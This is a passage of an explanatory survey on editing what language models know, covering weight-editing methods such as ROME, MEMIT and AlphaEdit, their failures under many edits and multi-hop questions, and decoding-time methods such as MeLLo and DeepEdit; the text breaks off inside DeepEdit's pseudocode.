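# Editing what a language model knows at decoding time: constrained generation for frozen and black-box models

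## What does it mean to edit a model's knowledge, and where can one intervene?

Knowledge editing means changing what a language model answers about particular facts while leaving its other answers alone. It is needed because a model learns facts during training, and some of those facts later change. Most early research edited models by changing their weights. Decoding-time editing leaves the weights unchanged and controls the text as the model generates it, so that newly supplied facts replace the old ones in its output.

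### From weights to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. According to Anthropic's product page for one of its models, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a million tokens come to roughly 555,000 words, so a token is on average a little more than half a word. From the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. The model computes these scores using a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. They hold what the model learned about the world in training, which is usually called parametric knowledge. A frozen model keeps the same weights while people use or edit it.

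A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of text-generation algorithms, use notation close to this:

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{\exp s_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \exp s_\theta(v \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the tokens the model has already written, $y_t$ a candidate for the next one, $\theta$ the weights, $s_\theta$ the logit and $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" and the only candidates are three single-token surnames, Starmer with a logit of 3, Sunak with 1 and Burnham with 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

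Decoding is the procedure that turns such probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is Starmer. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick Burnham about four times in a hundred. Either way, the chosen token joins the text and the model computes new logits for the next position, so a wrong name early in an answer becomes part of the context for everything after it. Taking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable sentence overall, as Welleck and colleagues point out.

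### Why anyone edits

In this case the improbable token is the correct one. Keir Starmer left office on July 20, 2026 (UK government, *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026), and Andy Burnham took over the same day (Scripps News, *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026 for that model, and Anthropic puts the cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1 in June, so neither model could have learned of the handover in training.

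One way to update a model's knowledge is to retrain it on newer text, but *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) calls retraining prohibitively expensive. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples, costs less but can overfit to them and erase earlier learning. *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this risk as one reason not to fine-tune often. Many users can do neither, because they can only send text to a company's servers and get text back. OpenAI, for example, lists fine-tuning as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra.

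OpenAI offers web search with the model, which may be enough for a question about the prime minister. But search works by adding text to the prompt, and when that text contradicts what the model learned in training, there must still be a way to determine which one the answer follows. A public search also won't return a firm's private records, which can contradict what the model learned too.

### The triple, the edit and the four tests

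Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer). An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) write this as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$ in *MQUAKE*, a set of test questions for editing methods, where $(s, r, o^*)$ is the edited fact. To test whether a model holds a fact, they put the subject and relation into a question or an unfinished sentence and compare the output with the object.

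Replacing an old answer with a new one suits some facts better than others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modifying a fact the model already holds from injecting one it lacks. A country has one head of government, so a new name replaces the old. But an edit that gives the musician Prince another sibling should leave Tyka Nelson as his sister, since a person can have several siblings.

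Many of the edits in this research are deliberately false. Zhong and colleagues built one set of questions from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between April 2021 and April 2023, and a larger set from invented changes. Invented facts make a cleaner test because a model is unlikely to produce the new answer from memory. They may also make the test harder, since real updates tend to fit the rest of what the model has learned.

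Let $f$ be the model before the edit and $f^*$ the system after it, which for a frozen model includes any components around the model. Let $f(x)$ be the answer to question $x$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) score edits in the same four ways. The examples below extend a case from Yao and colleagues, in which the edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan.

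| Test | Questions come from | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | the edits themselves, $E$ | $\operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)\in E}\ \mathbf{1}[f^*(x)=y]$ | "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" should give the University of Michigan |
| Generality | rewordings, $N(E)$ | $\operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)\in N(E)}\ \mathbf{1}[f^*(x)=y]$ | "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?" should give the same answer |
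| Locality | unrelated questions, $O(E)$ | $\operatorname{mean}_{x\in O(E)}\ \mathbf{1}[f^*(x)=f(x)]$ | "What is the capital of Japan?" should give whatever it gave before |
| Portability | consequences, $D(E)$ | $\operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)\in D(E)}\ \mathbf{1}[f^*(x)=y]$ | The city where Humphrey lived as a student should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor |

Researchers often write "generalization" for generality and "specificity" for locality. Yao and colleagues' definition of portability also covers questions that use an alias for the subject or reverse the relation. Ren and colleagues note that many studies leave portability out.

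Locality measures whether the new answer matches the old one, whether or not either is correct, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as a success and a method that does nothing gets a perfect score. In Jung and colleagues' results on zsRE, a standard question set, the unedited model scores 1.00 on locality and 0.28 on reliability. Its average over reliability, generality and locality is 0.52, higher than four of the nine editing methods compared. Locality scores also depend on which unrelated questions are used. Song and colleagues point out that zsRE picks them at random, while another set, CounterFact, picks questions with the same relation and object as the edit but a different subject. In the Humphrey case, that would mean asking about someone else who went to Trinity College. A clumsy edit is much more likely to change that answer than the answer to a question about the capital of Japan.

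There is also the matter of what counts as the model's answer. Song and colleagues observe that earlier studies mostly measured changes in the logits, which a user who sees only text cannot do. Their substitute looks for strings. For a question that the edit ought to affect, with returned text $y$, one of their scores is

$$\mathrm{TE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{c(y, o^*) + (1 - c(y, o))\big\}$$

where $c(a, b)$ is 1 if the text $a$ contains $b$ and 0 if it does not. The text should contain the new object and lack the old one. This is workable but crude: "Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer" is a perfectly good answer and earns half marks. Song and colleagues pair the string score with a second one, for which a separate model judges whether the answer implies the new fact and contradicts the old.

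### Why one edit should change many answers

Facts depend on one another, so a single edit requires a model to change answers that the edit never mentions. Cohen and colleagues call the full set of these changes the ripple effect. If Lionel Messi moves to a new team, his league and country of residence may also change. The size of the effect varies widely. Moving Rome from Italy to France would also move the Colosseum and change the language of the city's inhabitants, while giving Prince a new sibling would change few other facts. Nobody can list every consequence in advance and supply each as a separate edit, so the system has to work them out when they are needed to answer a question.

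Multi-hop questions test this. A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs a chain of two or more facts, and Zhong and colleagues define the chain as

$$\mathcal{C} = \langle (s_1, r_1, o_1), \ldots, (s_n, r_n, o_n) \rangle, \qquad o_i = s_{i+1}$$

so that the object of each fact is the subject of the next. The question names only the first subject, $s_1$, and asks for the last object, $o_n$. "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has two hops, from the country to the head of government and from there to the spouse. Change the first fact and the second has to be looked up afresh for a different person.

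Longer chains are hard because a system may have to combine the edits with facts the model already knows. One of Zhong and colleagues' questions asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before editing, the chain runs from the film character WALL-E to his creator Andrew Stanton, then to Stanton's employer Pixar, and then to Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. To reach the new answer, Beijing, the system also needs to know that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. Neither edit supplies that fact, so it must come from the model's parametric knowledge.

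*DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents a decoding-time method, uses the example question "The writer of the novel 1984 died in which continent?" From parametric knowledge alone, the chain goes from the novel to George Orwell, from Orwell to London, and from London to Europe. The paper then supplies two edited facts, that Orwell died in Bucharest and that Bucharest is in North America. The question mentions neither Orwell nor Bucharest, so its wording doesn't point to either edit. The paper also includes irrelevant facts alongside the useful ones, such as that Berlin is in Asia.

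### Four places to intervene

The softmax formula roughly shows where an editor can intervene. One can change the weights $\theta$, the prompt $x$ or the rule that picks each $y_t$, or correct the finished text.

**Weight editing** changes a small part of the model's weights $\theta$ so that it gives a new answer about a fact. The edited model then runs as before, with nothing to look up and no extra text in the prompt.

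In-context editing puts the edited facts in the prompt, before the question, and relies on the model to follow them. It takes little compute, and Cohen and colleagues found that a simple version scored best on their own test of ripple effects. Wang and colleagues object that users can't directly control what the model does with the facts or trace how the facts shaped the answer. Song and colleagues worry that putting confidential facts in a prompt discloses them to the company that runs the model.

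An editor can intervene during **decoding**, between the model's scores and the final text. Token-level methods change or mask the probabilities of single tokens. Jung and colleagues lower the score of the first token of the outdated answer. Step-level constraints, such as the one in *DeepEdit*, keep a whole step of reasoning only if it passes a test. Editing at decoding time can overlap with editing the prompt, since Jung and colleagues also place the new facts in the model's context.

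Song and colleagues intervene on the finished text. The model answers as usual, and a second, smaller model then either rewrites the outdated part of the answer or leaves it all unchanged. The edits stay on the user's side, and the wording around the correction stays largely intact. But the system retrieves only the edit most similar to the user's question. That looks like a poor fit for the question about *1984*, which needs two edits and resembles neither very closely.

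Published classifications treat decoding-time editing differently. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), a survey of the side effects of editing, lists decoding as a separate category of weight-preserving methods. Ren and colleagues have no separate category for it. Of their four families, two change the weights, one adds new parameters, and one keeps the new knowledge in an external memory. A decoding-time method that searches a fact store (an external list of edited facts) would presumably belong to the last. The two schemes classify methods by different properties, since where a system stores a new fact need not determine where that fact takes effect.

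### Three levels of access

What an editor can do depends on how much of the model they can access. Someone with the full weights can run the model on their own machines, read its internal states and intervene in all four places. They may still choose to keep the weights frozen, for example to avoid damaging the model's answers to other questions.

At the middle level, the user sees token probabilities or logits but cannot change the weights. Welleck and colleagues note that token-level methods generally assume at least this much access. These methods must also be able to influence which token comes next, so probabilities reported only after the text is complete are not enough.

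At the lowest level of access, the user sees only the text that a model returns, and the model is called a black box. An editor can still change the prompt and the finished text. The editor can also intervene in decoding between whole steps, because a program can request one step, examine it and decide what to send back. Even ordinary decoding settings may be unavailable, such as the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, so that values near zero make the choice of token almost greedy. AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5* requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset, and rules out the setting that restricts sampling to the few most probable tokens.

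## How do edits to the weights work, and where do they fail?

The best-known weight-editing methods first locate the weights that seem to hold a fact, then change only those. Researchers still compare new methods with three older ones of this kind: ROME and MEMIT from 2022, and AlphaEdit from 2024.

### A layer as a key-value memory

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector called a hidden state and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state. In its last step, the feed-forward part multiplies a vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get its output, $Wk$.

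*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, treats $W$ as a memory. The vector $k$ is a key that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and $Wk$ is the value stored under that key, which carries the model's information about the subject.

An experiment called causal tracing suggested where to edit. Researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the first run. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from feed-forward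 layers rather than attention, so the middle feed-forward layers looked like the place to edit.

### ROME: one fact in one layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) computes the subject's key $k_*$ by averaging $k$ at the last token of the subject's name over short random texts that end with that name. To find the new value $v_*$, it searches for a vector that, when substituted for $Wk_*$, makes the model predict the new object. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after an edit places it in Paris.

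The remaining step is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that stores the new pair and disturbs the old ones as little as possible. With the existing keys as the columns of $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Assume that $W$ was already the best fit to the old pairs, and write $C = KK^\top$. Solving with a Lagrange multiplier then gives $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$ for some column vector $\Lambda$, and the constraint fixes $\Lambda$:

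$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

The formula also predicts side effects. For any other key $k$, the stored value moves by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. Suppose keys have two dimensions, $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$. The value under $(0, 1)$ does not change, but the value under $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves by 60% of the intended change. An edit to one subject therefore also changes the values stored for subjects with similar keys.

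### MEMIT: thousands of facts over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to many facts at once. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new facts, $M_1$ their intended values, and $R = M_1 - WK_1$ the gap between intended and current values. MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the equation that $W$ already satisfied for the old pairs leaves

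$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to $W$, and $C_0$ is the estimate of $KK^\top$ multiplied by a weight that the editor chooses. A larger weight protects old facts at the expense of new ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT only asks for a small error.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first computes a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and this target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left, and so on through layer 8, so each layer makes a roughly equal share of the change. After 10,000 edits from zsRE, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and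 its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the same team applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

### AlphaEdit: keeping away from the old keys

MEMIT has to trade old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to end the trade by allowing only changes that have no effect on the keys to be preserved. They collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions that those keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues near zero. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ removes everything outside those directions. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the preserved values alone:

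$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The full update resembles MEMIT's, with $P$ doing the work of $C_0$ and with an extra term for the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the key to preserve. An update along $(0.8, -0.6)$ can store the new value under $(1, 0)$ without changing the value under $(0.6, 0.8)$. But the value under $(0, 1)$, which ROME's update didn't change, moves by three quarters of the intended change, in the opposite direction. The guarantee covers only the keys in the sample. It is also approximate in practice, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and Fang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.01 as zero.

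In their tests, Llama 3 8B received 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches. The edited model then gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. On questions about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, its score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

### Collapse after many edits

Facts keep changing, so an editing method has to work on a model that has already been edited. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by applying ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. Under both methods, scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily and the model lost earlier edits, though ROME lost almost three times as many as MEMIT.

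Ren and colleagues measured the same decline under stricter conditions. Many earlier studies fed the model the correct answer token by token and checked each prediction. Ren and colleagues let the model write its own answer and had a second model judge it. These are their reliability scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on zsRE, by number of edits:

| Method | 1 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
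| ROME | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

AlphaEdit withstands many more edits, but it also fails eventually. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran it with the original code and matched the published success rates at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested rated the new object more likely in only 48% to 49% of cases, which is close to chance. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 98%, though Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B recovered only to 69%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1.

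Two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, failed at 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the feed-forward part before adding it to the hidden state, which may break AlphaEdit's assumption that a change in $W$ passes directly to the hidden state. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores matched the published ones. They could not tell whether the released code or the editing itself caused this.

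### An explanation from geometry

Ren and colleagues propose a reason why small changes to the weights can do so much damage. Take one layer's hidden states for $n$ inputs, subtract their mean, and find the directions $u_k$ along which they vary. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how much they vary along $u_k$, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$ is the typical size of a hidden state's component in that direction. If an edit shifts a hidden state by $\Delta h$, the shift relative to that typical size is

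$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt n\,|u_k^\top \Delta h|}{\sigma_k}$$

A value above 1 means the edit moved the hidden state by more than its usual size in that direction. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 40 million times the smallest. A shift that is negligible in a high-variance direction can therefore be very large relative to the usual size in a low-variance one. If $T$ edits all shift the hidden state in the same direction, the distortion grows $T$-fold.

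The argument assumes that variation is very uneven across directions, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly fixed over a short run of edits. Ren and colleagues' measurements support the first assumption well. The third is weaker because the low-variance directions drift quickly as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues argue that this drift makes the actual damage worse than the formula predicts.

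The evidence that distorted hidden states cause wrong answers is weaker. Across different numbers of edits, the rank correlation between distortion and reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. But distortion and damage both grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero on so few data points. In the layers from 5 to 30 that Ren and colleagues checked, a single edit by any of the three methods pushed $R_k$ above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions, yet all three methods still work fairly well after one edit. A high $R_k$ therefore can't be enough to break a model. Ren and colleagues call the account "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory", which seems right.

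### Edits that the model can recite but not use

Even a few edits can fail when a question needs more than the edited fact. Zhong and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE-CF, their set of multi-hop questions with invented edits. GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions before editing and 7.4% after ROME had made the edits that each question depends on. (These figures follow a 2024 correction to the question set; the original figures were 43.4% and 7.6%.) The edits had mostly worked, since the model could recall 88.3% of the new facts when asked directly. MEMIT raised recall to 96.2%, but the model still answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9%, half the unedited model's score with the same prompting.

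The order in which a model works through its layers explains part of this. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that models identify the intermediate entity in early layers and look up the next fact about it in later ones. If the second fact is stored in an early layer, the model has already passed that layer by the time it has identified the entity. In the paper's tests on GPT-J, edits to the first fact of a two-hop question worked best at layer 5 (28.3% of questions right, against 3.3% at layer 20). Edits to the second fact worked better at layer 20 (10.0%, against 3.9%).

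He and colleagues therefore copied each edit into six layers, which raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain came from questions with the edit in the second hop, and accuracy fell when the edit was in the first hop. Some of the gain may be spurious. When the edit is in the second hop, the new object is also the final answer, and they found that ROME makes models give the new object even where it doesn't belong. Copying the edits also reduced the CounterFact score for leaving neighbouring facts alone, from 76.3 to 17.0.

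### Why reasoning models drift back

Ren and colleagues also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They compared weight editing with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a simple method that keeps the new facts as text, retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. After sequential edits from zsRE, the scores in percent were:

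| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.36 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.62 |
| SCR | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.26 |

The locality column evidently counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones, since the unedited model scores below 100. In a separate check on exact wording, SCR left 46% of unrelated answers unchanged after sequential edits, and AlphaEdit left 1.3%. So retrieval also has side effects, though much smaller ones.

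A general loss of reasoning ability does not explain AlphaEdit's low portability. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the model averaged 53.1% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 53.5% before editing. (After 100 ROME edits, it scored zero.) But its reasoning often led away from the edited fact. One edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a made-up constellation called Hornax. The model's reasoning started with Hornax, then treated it as the star's name and ended at Hercules. Another edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth. The model wrote "Dagobert?", then "Wait, no", misidentified Eteocles as a Frankish king and answered Clovis I. In the myth, the father is Oedipus, so reasoning that leaves the edit does not always return to the old fact.

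Edits fail in reasoning models partly because editing methods choose the new value to make the new object come next after a short prompt. A reasoning model does produce the object there, but it then writes hundreds more tokens, which draw on related facts that the edit left in place, such as the star's own name. When the model checks its first answer against those facts, the edited fact looks wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may also spread their knowledge more widely over the weights, which would make a local edit easier to override.

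### Old knowledge under the edit

Ordinary models can revert as well. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used ROME to change a model's answer about the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but went back to Biden when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words. They call this superficial editing.

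Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three kinds of prefix: a question, the old answer repeated, or a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. All of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded by the usual measure, yet the old answer came back in 73% of cases after a Wikipedia summary and in 35% after a question. These rates overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the test set was built from cases that had already shown the problem. The results still show that the old fact is in the model.

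To find out where the old answer came in, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the prefix and copied hidden states from one run into the other. In early layers, the prefix held back the build-up of the new answer at the subject's name, but the old answer did not build up there either. Certain attention heads, separate units within the attention part, added it in later layers to the hidden state at the last token, from which the model predicts the next word. Methods like ROME and AlphaEdit change feed-forward weights and leave these heads unchanged.

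Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, question whether such edits change the meaning of anything. They evaluated nine methods on four datasets and two models, adding two simple tests. The first used negation. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", but edited models tended to do so with all nine methods on all four datasets. They even answered "English" after an edit whose text was "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is *not* English". The second test asked whether a statement of the new fact was true or false, and every method scored far lower on it than on the usual questions.

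Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit ties the subject's name to the new word, mostly regardless of the words in between. They compare the edit to an adversarial attack, which makes the smallest change that forces a chosen output. The comparison fits methods that optimize for one short continuation, but not necessarily other ways of changing the weights, such as synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated texts written as if the new fact were true.

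### The case for editing weights

Weight edits still have practical advantages. In Ren and colleagues' timings, they added nothing to the time a model takes to answer, while SCR had to search for facts and process a longer prompt. However, SCR adds a new fact almost instantly, while a weight edit takes substantial computation. Weight edits also need no fact store that must be updated, searched and protected. Anyone who copies the edited weights gets the new fact, even on an offline device.

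Newer methods also do much to prevent collapse. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, over 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each edit, both methods compute a gradient that shows how the layer's output should change, then rescale it using a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. When Ma and colleagues removed the rescaling, performance collapsed at once. With it, earlier edits made later ones work better, the reverse of what happens with ROME.

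Ma and colleagues argue that a longer editing history gives better estimates of the gradients' mean and spread, which keep each update small and nearly at right angles to the others, so edits interfere less. Their proof assumes that the gradients' distribution drifts more slowly as editing continues. This can't be observed directly, though the running estimates do drift more slowly. They judge an edit by whether the model recalls the new fact, including when the prompt is reworded, and whether unrelated facts stay unchanged. None of these tests requires the model to reason from the new fact, so stability over 20,000 edits doesn't answer the objections from multi-hop questions or negation.

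*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) avoids accumulation by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding one neuron, whose weights a second network generates anew for each question. A filter sets the neuron to zero when the question seems unrelated to any edit. With up to 10,000 edits, the method outperformed the mass editors in the comparison, by the widest margin on locality. But the second network needs 50 steps to generate the neuron before the model can start answering, so the method loses the speed advantage of a weight edit.

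## How can checks on each reasoning step make a frozen model use a new fact?

In the tests on multi-hop questions, models with edited weights could usually state a new fact but seldom reasoned from it. Another approach keeps the new facts outside the model and has the model write its reasoning as a series of short statements. A program can then look up the edited facts closest to each statement and correct the statement before the model continues. The model still has to judge whether a statement and a fact conflict, but both are in its context, so this should be easier than setting aside something it learned in training.

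### MeLLo: answer first, then compare

Zhong and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, MeLLo (Memory-based Editing for Large Language Models), together with their MQuAKE questions. MeLLo turns each edit into a sentence with a hand-written template and saves it in a fact store. A separate retrieval model, Contriever, converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. MeLLo can then use the embeddings to find the stored fact closest in meaning to any new text.

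To answer a multi-hop question, the frozen model first writes a subquestion that covers one hop, then a tentative answer from its parametric knowledge. The program finds the stored fact closest to the subquestion and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes whether that fact contradicts its answer. If it does, the model adopts the answer from the fact; otherwise it keeps its own. It then writes another subquestion or gives the final answer. Four worked examples at the start of the prompt demonstrate this format.

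One of Zhong and colleagues' examples asks for the capital of the country of which Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen:

| Subquestion | Model's answer | Closest edited fact | Conflict? | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | No | Jared Kushner |
| What is Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Yes | Canada |
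| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | No | Ottawa |

The last subquestion is about Canada only because the previous answer changed. If the model had missed that conflict, it would have generated a subquestion about the capital of the United States and probably ended with Seattle, which is an edited fact but the wrong answer here. The lookup also returns the closest fact even when it is irrelevant, as with the Camerons. The conflict check therefore has to apply the useful edits and ignore the rest.

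When the store held only the edits for one question at a time, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the MQuAKE-CF questions correctly with MeLLo, compared with 11.8% after weight editing with MEMIT. GPT-3.5, whose weights are not public, reached 52.1% with MeLLo.

Missing facts do not explain most of GPT-3.5's errors in that test, since MeLLo retrieved every edit the answer needed for 88.1% of the questions. So on at least 36% of all questions, GPT-3.5 had the right edits in its prompt and still answered wrongly. (Zhong and colleagues' text puts accuracy at 73.1% when retrieval succeeds. Their current figures allow at most 59%, so the higher number probably predates the 2024 correction to the question set.)

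Some of these errors may come from the way MeLLo builds a chain. Wang and colleagues tried it with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on the question about the continent where the writer of *1984* died. The model failed to write the subquestion that would have led to the answer. MeLLo also cannot return to an earlier step to correct a mistake. Its prompt grows quickly because every subquestion, tentative answer, retrieved fact and verdict stays in it.

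Under MeLLo's rule, an edited fact enters the chain only if it contradicts an answer the model has already given. This suits outdated knowledge better than a firm's private records, because a model that has never seen those records may have no answer to contradict.

### DeepEdit: facts as candidate steps

DeepEdit, Wang and colleagues' method, treats both edited facts and the model's own statements as candidates for each step in the reasoning chain. In every iteration, the model writes one reasoning step at temperature 0. The program then retrieves the $N$ edited facts closest in meaning to that step, using embeddings from BERT, an older language model. Even a wrong step makes a good search query, since "George Orwell died in London" shares most of its wording with the edited fact "George Orwell died in Bucharest".

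The model's step and the $N$ facts together make $N + 1$ candidates. To stay in the running, a candidate must satisfy four step-level constraints:

| Constraint | A step must | It is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | differ from all earlier steps | loops |
| Coherence | relate to the step just before it | jumps to another subject |
| Receptiveness | contradict none of the edited facts | a return to outdated knowledge |
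| Pertinence | be relevant to the question and help to answer it | detours |

A verifier is a component that checks whether a step satisfies a constraint. DeepEdit's verifiers are language models with hand-written prompts. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used the same model to write the steps and to check them.

Some of these tests need many comparisons if applied literally. Checking a chain of $r$ steps for repetition means comparing $r(r-1)/2$ pairs, and each step must also be checked against all $k$ facts in the store. Wang and colleagues describe a shortcut for each. For conciseness, they compare a step only with the one before it, because they observed that repeated steps are usually adjacent. For receptiveness, they retrieve the facts closest to the step and check only those, since two sentences must be about the same thing to contradict each other.

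When the store holds thousands of facts, checking only the closest ones saves a lot of work, but any contradiction the retriever misses goes unchecked. The conciseness shortcut saves much less because DeepEdit limits a chain to five steps by default. Comparing every pair of steps in a five-step chain would take ten comparisons instead of four.

Pertinence is harder to test, because whether a step helped is often clear only at the end. An earlier version of the paper uses the five-step limit instead of a test, on the reasoning that unhelpful steps make a chain longer. In a later version, a prompted verifier also judges pertinence, and each candidate must pass all four tests.

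If several candidates pass, valid edited facts outrank the model's own step. The following pseudocode combines these parts. It uses a stack, a list from which the program always takes the item it added last.

```
input: question q, fact store F, number of facts N, step limit r = 5

stack ← [empty chain]
while the stack is not empty:
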